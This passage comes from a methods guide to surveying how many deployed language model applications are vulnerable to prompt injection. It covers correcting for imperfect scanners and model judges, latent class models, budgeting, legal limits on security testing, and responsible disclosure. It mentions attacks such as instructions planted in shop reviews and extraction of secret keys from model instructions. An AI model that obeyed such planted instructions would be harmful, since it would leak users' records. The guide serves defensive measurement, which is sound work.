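Weighting the flagged and cleared groups by their shares of all 400 applications, as in the previous example, also gives 35.7%. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that this method and the best-tuned PPI++ are equivalent in large samples when labels are yes or no. Both methods have the smallest variance that any standard method can achieve with these data. PPI has a larger variance, and Rogan–Gladen has the largest.

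The Rogan–Gladen estimator does poorly here because it uses the checked applications only to measure the test's accuracy, even though the share of them that are vulnerable is itself an estimate of prevalence. Leaving out that share makes sense when a laboratory has assembled the validation samples, since their mix of sick and healthy people is arbitrary, but it wastes information when the checked applications are a random sample. The loss is greatest with a weak test. With a J of 0.14, λ is about 7, so a chance difference of 5 points between the flagged shares moves the estimate by 36 points.

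Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and choose the better one. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Two language models served as judges, with J values from 0.14 to 0.46, and the researchers used people's choices for only a tenth of the comparisons. They repeated the analysis with 1,000 random splits of the data:

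| Method | Average width of the 90% intervals, in percentage points | How often the intervals contained the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 | Always |
| PPI | 35 to 44 | Slightly more than 90% of the time |
| PPI++ and the weighted groups | 27 to 30 | About 90% of the time |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals covered most of the range from 0% to 100%, so they were almost useless for telling which model people preferred. Intervals from the judges' uncorrected verdicts were worse, because for some pairs of models they never contained the true rate. PPI++ also gained little from these judges, since the 41 to 49 human-labelled comparisons alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. With judges this weak, a surveyor could do about as well using only the human labels.

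The Rogan–Gladen estimator has one practical advantage, which is that it can use accuracy data from elsewhere. This is risky if the judge's accuracy varies. Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (a J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen:

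| Method | Estimated lead, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same accuracy figures for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate accuracy figures | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with the same accuracy figures for both models produced a larger error than not correcting, and the interval did not reflect that error. With separate figures for each model, the interval was no longer misleading but was too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimate had the right model ahead, but its interval did not contain the true lead of 4.8 points.

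In mathematics, the judge's accuracy was higher and more similar for the two models, with J values of 0.40 and 0.52. The models' true scores were almost equal, but the Rogan–Gladen estimator with shared accuracy figures still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference. A survey of applications built on several models should therefore check a random sample from each model's group.

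## Estimating prevalence without a trusted reference test

Every correction so far has relied on specialists to identify which applications were vulnerable. But specialists miss flaws, and a week of failed attacks doesn't prove that an application is secure. Without a trustworthy reference standard, surveyors can either work out the range of prevalences that fits a plausible range of test accuracy or compare several imperfect tests with one another.

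### Bounds on prevalence

Suppose a scanner flags 30% of applications, and the surveyors know only that its sensitivity is between 50% and 80% and its specificity between 92% and 98%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives a prevalence for each combination of these limits:

| | Specificity 92% | Specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 50% | 52% | 58% |
| Sensitivity 80% | 31% | 36% |

True prevalence therefore lies between 31% and 58%, sampling error aside. If the 30% came from a random sample of 400 applications, sampling error would widen the range to between 24% and 68%. A larger sample could narrow it back to 31% to 58%, but no further. The bounds give no reason to think that the middle of the range is more likely than the ends.

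The limits on accuracy need separate evidence. If planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, the share of them a scanner detects could serve as an upper limit on its sensitivity. The share it detects of flaws that several other scanners missed might serve as a lower limit.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, studied such bounds for language model judges whose errors may depend on each other in any way. With no information about accuracy, the range is 0% to 100% however many judges there are, because the same verdicts could come from judges that flag vulnerable and sound applications equally often. It doesn't help to assume that judges flag vulnerable applications at least as often as sound ones, since that still allows the two rates to be equal. Minimum values for sensitivity and specificity do help. If p is the flagged share and π the true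 prevalence:

(p + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity ≤ π ≤ p / minimum sensitivity

For the scanner that flags 30%, a minimum sensitivity of 50% and a minimum specificity of 92% give a prevalence range of 24% to 60%. This is wider than the earlier range of 31% to 58% because sensitivity and specificity can now each be as high as 100%.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer tried the method on 1,000 responses, of which experts had judged 65% to be toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56% of the 1,000 responses, and treating its measured accuracy as a minimum gave bounds of 50–71% on the share that was toxic. Claude 2 detected only 35% of the toxic responses, so its bounds were wider, at 16–79%. Allowing for uncertainty in the accuracy figures widened GPT-4's bounds to 47–74%.

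When the researchers used only the number of judges that flagged each response, the bounds were 35% to 73%, because a count doesn't distinguish a good judge's vote from a poor one's. For another 28,194 responses, only counts were available, and the bounds were 55% to 100%. Surveyors should therefore keep every test's result for every application.

Sometimes surveyors only need to know whether prevalence is below a certain limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share that a judge flags. The same conversion works with ranges. If 40% of applications were vulnerable, the scanner in the example would flag at least 0.50 × 40% + 0.02 × 60%, or 21%. A flagged share below 21% would therefore show that prevalence is under 40%, again ignoring sampling error. Surveyors who used the midpoints of the ranges, 65% and 95%,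 would set the limit at 29%, but if the scanner flagged 28%, the true prevalence could be as high as 54%.

Setting limits on a judge's error rates can also improve an estimate based on human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combined a small set of human labels with many labels from a judge, and restricted the judge's error rates to ranges. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods without such limits. If researchers instead fix the error rates at wrong values, the estimate is biased no matter how large the sample is. The method treats human labels as correct, so it cannot correct for flaws that the experts missed.

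### Two tests and two populations

The statisticians Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to estimate prevalence and test accuracy together, without knowing the true state of any individual. Their method is a latent class model, in which "latent" refers to the unobserved true state. In its simplest form it uses two tests on two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its three assumptions:

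1. The two populations have different prevalences.
2. Each test is equally accurate in both populations.
3. The tests are independent given the true state. Among vulnerable applications, for example, those that one scanner misses are no harder for the other scanner to detect.

Suppose surveyors run scanners A and B on 1,000 email assistants from small developers and 1,000 from large ones:

| Result | Small developers | Large developers |
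|---|---|---|
| Both scanners flag it | 290 | 100 |
| Only scanner A flags it | 230 | 140 |
| Only scanner B flags it | 90 | 60 |
| Neither flags it | 390 | 700 |

The six unknowns are two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. Each column must add up to 1,000, so it contains three free frequencies. The two columns together provide six, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns.

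The solution starts from how often the scanners agree. Scanner A flags 52% of the small developers' assistants and scanner B flags 38%. If their results were unrelated, both would flag 0.52 × 0.38, or 19.76%. They actually both flag 29%, an excess of 9.24 percentage points. For large developers the excess is 10% − 0.24 × 0.16, or 6.16 points. Under the third assumption, the scanners agree more than chance predicts only because both respond to the true state:

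excess = π(1 − π) × J_A × J_B

Here J_A and J_B are the scanners' values of Youden's index (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The flagged shares also differ between the populations, by 28 points for scanner A and 22 for scanner B. If d is the difference between the two prevalences, then J_A × d = 0.28 and J_B × d = 0.22. Multiplying these gives J_A × J_B × d² = 0.0616, and dividing each excess by this product removes the scanners' accuracy:

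small developers: π(1 − π) = 1.5d²

large developers: π(1 − π) = d²

Prevalences of 60% and 20% give d = 0.4, which satisfies both equations. The scanners' J values are therefore 0.28/0.4 = 0.70 and 0.22/0.4 = 0.55. Scanner A's false-alarm rate is 52% − 0.70 × 60%, or 10%, so its specificity is 90% and its sensitivity is 80%. The same calculation gives scanner B a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 60%.

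Simple rules for combining the scanners would have done worse. Counting an assistant as vulnerable if either scanner flags it gives estimates of 61% and 30%, and requiring both to flag it gives 29% and 10%.

The equations have a second solution, with prevalences of 40% and 80%, that fits the counts equally well. It is the first solution with the labels "vulnerable" and "sound" exchanged, so scanner A flags 10% of vulnerable assistants and 80% of sound ones. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* notes that outside knowledge usually makes the choice easy. Surveyors can exclude the second solution by requiring each scanner to flag vulnerable applications more often than sound ones.

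These estimates are less precise than those from a perfect test. The 60% estimate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for a perfect test on the same assistants. With 100 assistants in each population, the margin of error for the 60% estimate would be about 20 points. Rare conditions can require very large samples. In simulations for a bovine tuberculosis trial, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* found that 50,000 samples would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 points.

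Using more tests reduces the number of populations needed. According to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, Hui and Walter's method needs at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) populations for R tests, so two tests need two populations but three need only one.

### Choosing the two populations

Two populations with the same prevalence provide no more information than one large population, and two with similar prevalences provide little more. If the true prevalences were 60% and 50%, the margin of error for the 60% would grow from about 6 points to about 25. Surveyors should therefore look for groups whose prevalences are likely to differ widely, such as new products and products that have had years of security testing.

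But groups with very different prevalences may also have different kinds of flaws, which would break the assumption of equal accuracy. Large developers may have fixed the obvious weaknesses, leaving only subtle ones. If the sensitivity of both scanners were 20 points lower for large developers' assistants, at 60% and 40%, and everything else stayed the same, the model would estimate prevalences of 55% and 8% instead of 60% and 20%.

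Surveyors could not detect a false assumption from the counts, because six unknowns can fit six frequencies perfectly either way. They could reduce the risk by comparing groups of applications that use the same underlying model and the same types of tools. A third population would also provide more frequencies than unknowns, so a poor fit would suggest that an assumption is false.

### When tests share their errors

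Two scanners that use the same attack collection tend to miss the same applications, and two that use the same judge tend to raise the same false alarms. Either overlap violates the assumption that their errors are independent.

Suppose a fifth of vulnerable assistants resist every attack in the collection both scanners use, so that the scanners flag them at the same rate as sound ones. The model cannot distinguish them from sound assistants, and it estimates a prevalence of 48% for small developers instead of 60%. A shared judge could instead raise the estimate. If it misclassifies the replies of a tenth of sound assistants so that both scanners flag them at the same rate as vulnerable ones, the model counts these assistants as vulnerable.

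| Shared errors | Estimate for small developers (true prevalence 60%) | Estimate for large developers (true prevalence 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% |
| A fifth of vulnerable assistants look sound | 48% | 16% |
| A tenth of sound assistants look vulnerable | 64% | 28% |
| Both | 52% | 24% |

Shared misses lower the prevalence estimates, and shared false alarms raise them. The estimated accuracy also remains too high. In the second row, scanner A's estimated sensitivity is still 80%, but its actual sensitivity across all vulnerable assistants is 66%. In the extreme case, two copies of a scanner that always gave identical results would appear to be perfect tests, and the estimated prevalence would be the share of assistants they flag.

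Language model judges often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that judges share training data, model families and later stages of training, so the errors of judges from different companies may still not be independent.

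Tests that work in different ways are a better choice. For example, a scanner that sends attacks could be paired with a specialist who reads the application's code and settings. Even these two may miss some of the same vulnerabilities, because a subtle flaw can be hard to find by any method.

### Prior ranges and a single population

Bayesian versions of the model add prior distributions for the unknowns, based on evidence from outside the survey. These priors make it possible to use two tests on a single population. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* explains that this design has five unknowns but only three free frequencies, so at least two unknowns need informative priors.

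The small developers' assistants show how much the priors matter. Each of these pairs of specificities fits the four counts exactly, but with a different prevalence:

| Specificity of scanner A | Specificity of scanner B | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 53% |
| 90% | 95% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 68% |

If the surveyors' priors allowed specificities from 85% to 100% for scanner A and from 90% to 100% for scanner B, testing even a million assistants could not narrow the prevalence estimate further than 53% to 68%. Within that range, the shape of the priors would determine the estimate. A report should therefore state the priors and show how the result changes under other reasonable ones.

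Checking the flagged applications by hand can supply the missing information about specificity. Suppose reviewers check the small developers' flagged assistants and correctly remove every false alarm. Of the vulnerable assistants that remain, scanner A flagged 480 and scanner B flagged 360, including 288 that both flagged. Scanner B therefore found 288 of scanner A's 480, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all vulnerable assistants, the total is 360/0.60, or 600.

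Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. It needs no reference standard for the cleared assistants, which experts find hardest to classify. But if the vulnerable assistants that scanner A misses are also harder for scanner B to detect, the true total is higher than 600.

### Models that allow dependence

Statisticians have extended the latent class model to tests with related errors. According to *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, the most common approaches are to add a term for each dependent pair of tests or to add an unobserved trait that affects several tests. In a language model application, this trait might be how easily attacks succeed against the assistant.

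Each dependence term adds an unknown to estimate from the same data. With two scanners and two populations, adding one term for vulnerable applications and another for sound ones would raise the number of unknowns from six to eight, but there are only six free frequencies. Four tests on one population give 15 free frequencies and nine unknowns, which leaves room for at most six dependence terms. There are 12 possible terms, because each of the six pairs of tests can have one for vulnerable applications and one for sound ones.

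Surveyors must therefore decide in advance which tests are likely to share errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, used two antibody tests and two tests that look for the bacterium itself. It allowed for dependence within each pair but treated the two pairs as independent of each other. A survey of applications could do the same with two scanners and two code reviews.

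Using the data to choose which tests to treat as dependent is risky. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, two of which were dependent among people with the disease, and fitted a model that wrongly assumed independence. Three common checks of the model's fit identified the dependent pair in only 10% to 12% of cases and wrongly pointed to the other two tests in 50% to 65%. This is probably because the model fits the dependent tests' agreement by estimating that both are highly accurate, which leaves the agreement between the other two unexplained.

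The checks also detected no problem with the model's overall fit in about a quarter to a third of cases, so a good fit is weak evidence that errors are independent. The model tended to underestimate prevalence and overestimate the sensitivity of the dependent tests, typically by about 9 points.

### What the latent class represents

Some statisticians object to the whole approach. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, argue that a test's accuracy is not well defined if only the tests define the disease. The model finds two groups that explain the pattern of results, but these may not be the people with and without the disease. With three tests on one population, it is impossible to tell from the data whether errors are independent. With more tests, different assumptions about dependence can fit the same data and give very different estimates of accuracy.

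Three hearing tests on 666 subjects, whose true hearing status was known from a reference standard, illustrate the problem. The latent class model estimated that 54% had impaired hearing, but the true figure was 42%. It estimated the tests' sensitivities at 84%, 76% and 90%, but the true values were 66%, 63% and 75%. For the 162 subjects who were negative on all three tests, the model estimated the chance of impairment at below 1%, but 23% were impaired. The tests tended to err on the same subjects, in both the impaired and unimpaired groups, and the model counted this agreement as evidence of accuracy.

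A survey of applications could go wrong in the same way. If both scanners look for replies that comply with an injected instruction, the latent class may be assistants whose language model can be misled. Some of these assistants cannot send anything, so they do not meet the case definition for email assistants, which requires a confidential record to leave the mailbox. The latent class model would then give a precise estimate of how common it is for assistants to be misled, rather than how common it is for them to meet the case definition.

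Pepe and Janes advised strongly against using the method with only three tests. They were milder in their published article, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), where they called for a careful justification of the assumptions about dependence, based partly on a clear definition of the disease and on knowledge of how the tests work.

MacLean, Kohli and colleagues (2022) give an example of such a justification in *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*. They studied tuberculosis outside the lungs, for which no perfect test exists. They first drew a diagram of what each test measures. Three tests were designed to detect the bacterium, and a fourth to detect a sign, such as inflammation, that other diseases can also cause. They therefore used four classes instead of two, one for each combination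 of tuberculosis (present or absent) and the sign (present or absent). They also added a term for the amount of bacteria in a sample, because a small amount could cause several tests to miss the same patient.

Combining the tests by a fixed rule instead also depends on assumptions. By the model's estimates for tuberculosis around the lungs, a rule that required one positive test misclassified 26% of people without the disease as ill, and a rule that required two missed 24% of people with it. MacLean and colleagues also checked whether patients with a higher estimated probability of tuberculosis had received treatment more often, but acknowledged that no ideal way to validate such a model exists.

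The same approach would suit email assistants. Surveyors could use separate classes for assistants whose model follows a stranger's instructions and assistants that leak a record, and report only the prevalence of leaks. This would answer the objection about definitions, but the estimate would still depend on assumptions about shared errors that the surveyors could not fully test.

### Use on language models

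Three searches of a preprint archive for papers from 2025 onwards found no survey that used a latent class model to study deployed language model applications. Such a survey may still exist, because the searches used terms about language model judges rather than application surveys, and did not cover news or the wider web.

The closest study the searches found, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), asked seven language models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts. On the easier of two sets of questions, the ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones, because a model that misjudges an answer once will usually misjudge it again.

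Zhang and Martinez first used a latent class model that assumed independent judgments. Its 95% intervals contained the true share of correct answers in only 57% of the 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, and it underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42. They then switched to a beta-binomial model, like the one for repeated code scans, which requires at least five judgments per answer if the strength of the correlation between judgments is unknown. The new intervals contained the true share in 90% of the combinations but were often very wide.

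The revised model still needed a reasonably good judge. When Youden's index was below 0.2, its estimate of the share of correct answers was wrong by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 3 points when the index was above 0.8. Adding human labels for a tenth of the answers reduced the average error from 12 points to 3 across the 35 combinations in which the judge did better than chance. Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled answers to match the full set's mix of correct and incorrect answers, so randomly chosen labels would probably help less.

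## Planning, comparing and reporting a survey

A survey plan starts with the decision that the estimate will inform, because that decision determines how precise the estimate must be. Suppose an insurer will stop covering losses from email assistants if more than 35% of them are vulnerable, and a small pilot suggests a prevalence of about 45%. The margin of error then has to be 10 percentage points or less. If the pilot had suggested 80%, a margin of 40 points would have been enough, and the insurer could have paid for far fewer tests.

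### Dividing the budget

The earlier survey covered 400 applications, and its accuracy check used 50 known-vulnerable and 100 known-sound ones. Its standard error was 7.4 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about 14.5 points, too wide for the insurer. Surveying another 400 applications would lower the standard error to 6.8 points. Adding 50 known-vulnerable applications to the accuracy check instead would lower it to 6.2.

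The variance has three parts, and doubling a sample halves only the part that comes from it. The flagged share accounts for 32% of the variance, sensitivity for 60% and specificity for 8%. Doubling the 400 surveyed applications therefore reduces the total variance by 16%, while doubling the 50 known-vulnerable ones reduces it by 30%. Starting from the original plan, adding one known-vulnerable application reduces the variance about as much as adding 15 surveyed ones.

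The best use of extra money changes when vulnerable applications are rare. These are the standard errors, in percentage points, for the same scanner at two levels of true prevalence:

| Change to the plan | Prevalence 45% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| 400 more surveyed applications | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| 50 more known-vulnerable applications | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| 50 more known-sound applications | 7.3 | 4.0 |

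At 5%, false alarms matter far more than missed cases, so the known-sound applications become the better purchase.

For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when each sample's size is proportional to √(V/c), where V is the numerator of that sample's fraction in the variance formula and c is the cost per application. If a known application of either kind costs four times as much as a surveyed one, the rule gives about 400 surveyed, 97 known-vulnerable and 52 known-sound applications. The surveyors could therefore lower the standard error from 7.4 to 6.6 points at no extra cost by checking the scanner on 100 vulnerable applications and 50 sound ones, instead of 50 and 100.

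A better test may help more than any of these changes. If stronger attacks raised the scanner's sensitivity from 60% to 80%, the original plan would have a standard error of 5.0 points. Even if the surveyors had to halve the sample to 200 applications to run those attacks, the standard error would be 6.0 points.

With the original scanner, the insurer could bring the margin down to 9.9 points by surveying 700 applications and testing the scanner on 150 known-vulnerable and 100 known-sound ones. If the true prevalence is 45%, about half of such surveys would still produce an estimate below 45% and an interval that includes 35%. For an 80% chance of excluding 35%, the standard error has to be about 3.6 points, which the more sensitive scanner would achieve with the same numbers of applications. If many of the applications share a plugin or a model, the surveyors also need to multiply the number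 surveyed by the design effect.

### What surveyors may test without consent

The main anti-hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, last updated in May 2022, instructs federal prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended and carried out good-faith security research. The research must be done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The results must be used mainly to make that kind of product, or its users, safer.

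Under the same policy, prosecutors will not charge someone merely for breaking the terms of a web service that is open to the public. They may charge someone who has permission to use only one account on a service and enters somebody else's. Persuading a live shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's order may therefore put surveyors at more risk of prosecution than sending hostile messages to their own mailboxes, which they have filled with invented records. A clear cease-and-desist letter ends any permission the surveyors had, so they must stop testing that application and should count it as a refusal.

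The policy guides prosecutors and gives researchers no enforceable rights. Mondaq notes that it has no effect on civil claims, so an operator could still sue. An operator can also close the surveyors' accounts. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage independent safety research through the implicit threat of account bans.

A separate US rule, section 1201 of copyright law, forbids getting around technical locks on protected works. The Federal Register (2024) records no opposition to renewing its exemption for good-faith security research. Researchers had also asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful outputs of AI systems. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Register of Copyrights advised against it because the obstacles to this research came from companies' control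 of their platforms, not from the ban on breaking locks. The U.S. Copyright Office has since opened the next round of exemption reviews, and any exemptions it renews would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

British law is stricter, because the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* prohibits unauthorised access to computer material and gives researchers no statutory defence. In a committee debate in February 2026, the opposition spokesman Ben Spencer proposed a review of whether they need one (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The government announced its own plans that May. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed on the plans, that the defence would cover only scans of internet-facing systems, and only by British nationals with an accreditation that about 300 people hold. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified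 a flaw.

Such a defence would be of little use for a prevalence survey, because prompt injection tests go beyond scanning and surveyors who stop at the first sign of a flaw cannot tell whether it is a false alarm. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp Launches Report Showing UK Lagging Behind Peer Nations* lists France, Germany and Australia among the places that have already updated their laws. A survey that covers several countries therefore needs legal advice in each, and results from a sampling frame restricted to countries with permissive laws describe only those countries.

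### Safe harbours and the sample

Some companies promise in advance not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, which is known as a safe harbour. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for organisations, introduced one for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts it also waives some restrictive terms of service and supports researchers if a third party pursues a claim over the authorised work. HackerOne says it covers attempts to bypass safety measures or provoke unintended outputs. Each organisation has to switch it on and still decides which of its products researchers may test.

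The promise applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. If a shop adopts it but its chatbot runs on another company's model, that company is not bound by the promise and could still close the account through which the messages arrive. Surveyors therefore need to check both companies' terms. Policies also differ in their wording. IBM (2025), for example, requires research to avoid harm to IBM as well as to individuals and the public.

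Restricting a survey to products with a safe harbour would make it legally simple but could badly bias the result. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the disclosure policies that mention AI and in 18% of the others. Overall, only about a fifth of the 264 vendors they studied had such a clause. If 20% of those vendors' products were vulnerable and 50% of the other vendors' products were, the true prevalence would be 44%, but the survey's estimate would be 20%.

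If surveyors ask every owner for consent, some will refuse. Suppose they draw 600 working assistants at random, the owners of 200 refuse, and the corrected prevalence among the other 400 is 45%. Before accounting for sampling error, the prevalence across all 600 could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the 200 are vulnerable, to 63%, if all of them are.

The surveyors can state a more plausible range before they see the results. If they assume that the refusers' assistants are between 0.5 and 1.5 times as likely to be vulnerable as the rest, the prevalence across all 600 is between 38% and 53%. They could also choose 40 of the refusers at random and make them a better offer, such as a free assessment whose results stay private. Even 30 acceptances would provide some evidence about a group otherwise missing from the survey.

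### Live systems and copies

Attacks on live systems can hurt people who never agreed to take part. For example, a hostile instruction planted in a real shop's reviews could reach its customers. Surveyors can avoid most of this risk by using their own accounts, inventing all the data, and giving the attack a destination they control, such as their own email address. They should stop once the outcome is clear and should never open a real person's record to confirm a leak.

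Sending many messages is also a problem, because each one costs the owner money, and some of the chatbots that Kaya and colleagues visited had already run out of prepaid credit. Ten messages are unlikely to exhaust a small shop's credit, but the 1,000 required for the reference standard might. Some vendors' policies also forbid any action that could harm their language model systems. Surveyors should therefore run the long tests on systems whose owners have agreed to them, or on copies.

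Surveyors can install their own copy of a product and attack it thousands of times without affecting anyone, but the copy may behave differently from the live version. In *Chasing Shadows*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Evertz, Risse and colleagues put a secret key in a model's instructions and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 types of attack. They repeated this with compressed versions of several models, which store numbers less precisely to run on cheaper hardware. The original CodeLlama 7b leaked the key in 18% to 19% of attempts. One distributor's 4-bit version leaked it in 15%, and another's in 58%. Surveyors who knew only that a product used "CodeLlama 7b, 4-bit" could get either result from their copy.

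A copy is therefore another imperfect test, and surveyors can measure its accuracy by running a harmless attack, such as one that makes the assistant reply with a code word, on both the copy and the live version of 40 products. Suppose the attack works on 12 live products, on the copies of 11 of those, and on the copies of four products that resist it when live. For that attack, the copies have a sensitivity of 92% (11 of 12) and a specificity of 86% (24 of 28). These figures may not hold for a harmful attack if the live products have filters that block only dangerous actions.

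### Telling the owners

Surveyors should report each confirmed flaw privately to the application's owner and allow time for a repair before publishing anything that would help an attacker. If the flaw is in a shared plugin, they should tell the plugin's maker first, because one fix can protect thousands of sites. If the flaw is in a model's behaviour, the model's developer may also be interested. OpenAI, for example, invites reports from hackers acting in good faith and has separate rules for its bug bounty programme, which pays for reports.

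Reporting flaws early can distort the survey's results if owners or plugin makers repair other sampled applications before the surveyors test them. Surveyors can reduce this problem by testing all applications that share a component within a few days of each other. They should report a flaw that exposes real people's data before the survey ends, even if the repair alters the count.

The published report doesn't need to name vulnerable products, because prevalence is an aggregate figure. When Evertz and colleagues reviewed other researchers' papers for mistakes, they listed every paper but published only the totals for each mistake, and they offered to discuss individual cases privately with the authors.

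### Comparing one year with the next

Suppose the insurer repeats the survey a year later, and the scanner flags 24% of assistants instead of 30%. Using last year's accuracy figures, the corrected prevalence falls from 45% to 35%. But if developers have blocked some of the scanner's messages, its sensitivity may have fallen from 60% to 47%. Using 47%, the corrected prevalence is still 45%.

The accuracy check therefore has to be repeated in every round, including the check on the judge. Evertz and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-4 to identify hate speech in the same tweets. The versions detected 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful tweets. The published accuracy figures imply that 37.5% of the tweets were hateful, and that the three versions flagged 35%, 16% and 26% of all tweets. Someone tracking hate speech with "GPT-4" could have reported that it had halved when only the judge had changed.

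Reusing old accuracy figures saves money but carries the same risk as using one set of figures for two models. A confidence interval for the change in Youden's index can help detect the problem, but an interval that includes zero doesn't show that reusing the figures is safe. In Fiedler's mathematics example, the interval was −0.25 to 0.02, and the shared correction was still misleading.

Doubling the human labels there narrowed the PPI++ interval from 14 points to 8. In the biology example, where the judge was poor, doubling them also narrowed the interval but left it in the wrong place.

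The underlying models can change without announcement. In the secret-key experiment, one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and the next version in 16.1%. For an assistant that leaked at those rates, the chance of at least one breach in ten attempts would have risen from 38% to 83%, and the assistant would have newly met the case definition for vulnerable although its developer had changed nothing. GPT-4o's rate fell from 1.0% to 0.1%. Such a shift is a real change in prevalence, but it is weak evidence about the developers of the applications. Surveyors can detect it by running a simple application of their own on each major model, keeping its code unchanged and testing it in every round.

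The mix of products can change too. Suppose 10% of assistants that ask before sending a message are vulnerable, compared with 50% of those that send without asking. If the second kind grows from a fifth of the market to half, overall prevalence rises from 18% to 30%, although neither kind has become more vulnerable. Reporting each kind separately and recalculating the new overall prevalence with the old mix shows how much of the rise comes from the change in mix.

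Testers usually improve between rounds, so in the second year the surveyors could run both last year's scanner and a stronger one on the same assistants. Suppose the old scanner flags 24% and the new one 37%. Comparing the new scanner's 37% with the first year's 30% would suggest a rise. But if the new scanner has a sensitivity of 75% and the same specificity of 95%, its corrected estimate is 46%, close to the old scanner's 45%. Running both also lets the surveyors retire the old scanner in the third year without breaking the series. Similarly, if the case definition changes to use a new collection of attacks, the surveyors should report one round under both definitions.

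The fixed part of the test has to stay secret. Evertz and colleagues trained a model to find flaws in code and deliberately included a fifth of the test questions in its training data. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by between 0.08 and 0.11. An application could similarly become resistant to a published set of attack messages but remain vulnerable to others.

Retesting the same applications, called a panel, measures change more precisely than drawing a new sample. Suppose 120 of 400 assistants are flagged in the first year and 96 in the second, with 40 no longer flagged and 16 newly flagged. The flagged share has fallen by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. With two separate samples of 400, the margin would be 6.1 points, so the fall could be due to chance.

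But a panel becomes less representative over time. It contains no new products, and the owners of its products have received reports of their flaws, so they may have repaired more than other owners have. A reasonable compromise is to retest half of the old sample each year and replace the other half with newly sampled products. If the retested half improves much faster than the new half, the survey itself is probably the reason.

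### What the report should contain

Epidemiologists have agreed lists of what a study should report. STROBE covers observational studies, including prevalence surveys, and STARD covers studies of how accurate a test is. STARD-BLCM extends STARD to Bayesian latent class models. Adapted to language model applications, they give this checklist:

| Item | What to report | Adapted from |
|---|---|---|
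| Case definition | Unit, type of flaw, attacker's access, attempt budget, outcome and threshold | STROBE |
| Sampling frame | Where the list came from, what it leaves out and how the surveyors drew from it | STROBE |
| Refusals | Numbers drawn, ineligible, refused, unreachable and tested, with reasons | STROBE |
| Dates | When the surveyors made the list, closed the attack collection and ran the tests | STROBE |
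| Versions | Application, settings, underlying model, tester and judge, as exactly as possible | STARD |
| Attempts | Number per application, choice of attacks, resets and interrupted tests | STARD |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity of the whole test and of the judge, with the counts behind them | STARD |
| Harm | Any disruption or exposure of data that the tests caused | STARD |
| Raw counts | Applications flagged and cleared, in total and in each group | STROBE and STARD |
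| Estimate | Uncorrected and corrected prevalence, method and interval | STROBE |
| Latent class model, if used | Assumptions about shared errors, priors, and results under other reasonable choices | STARD-BLCM |

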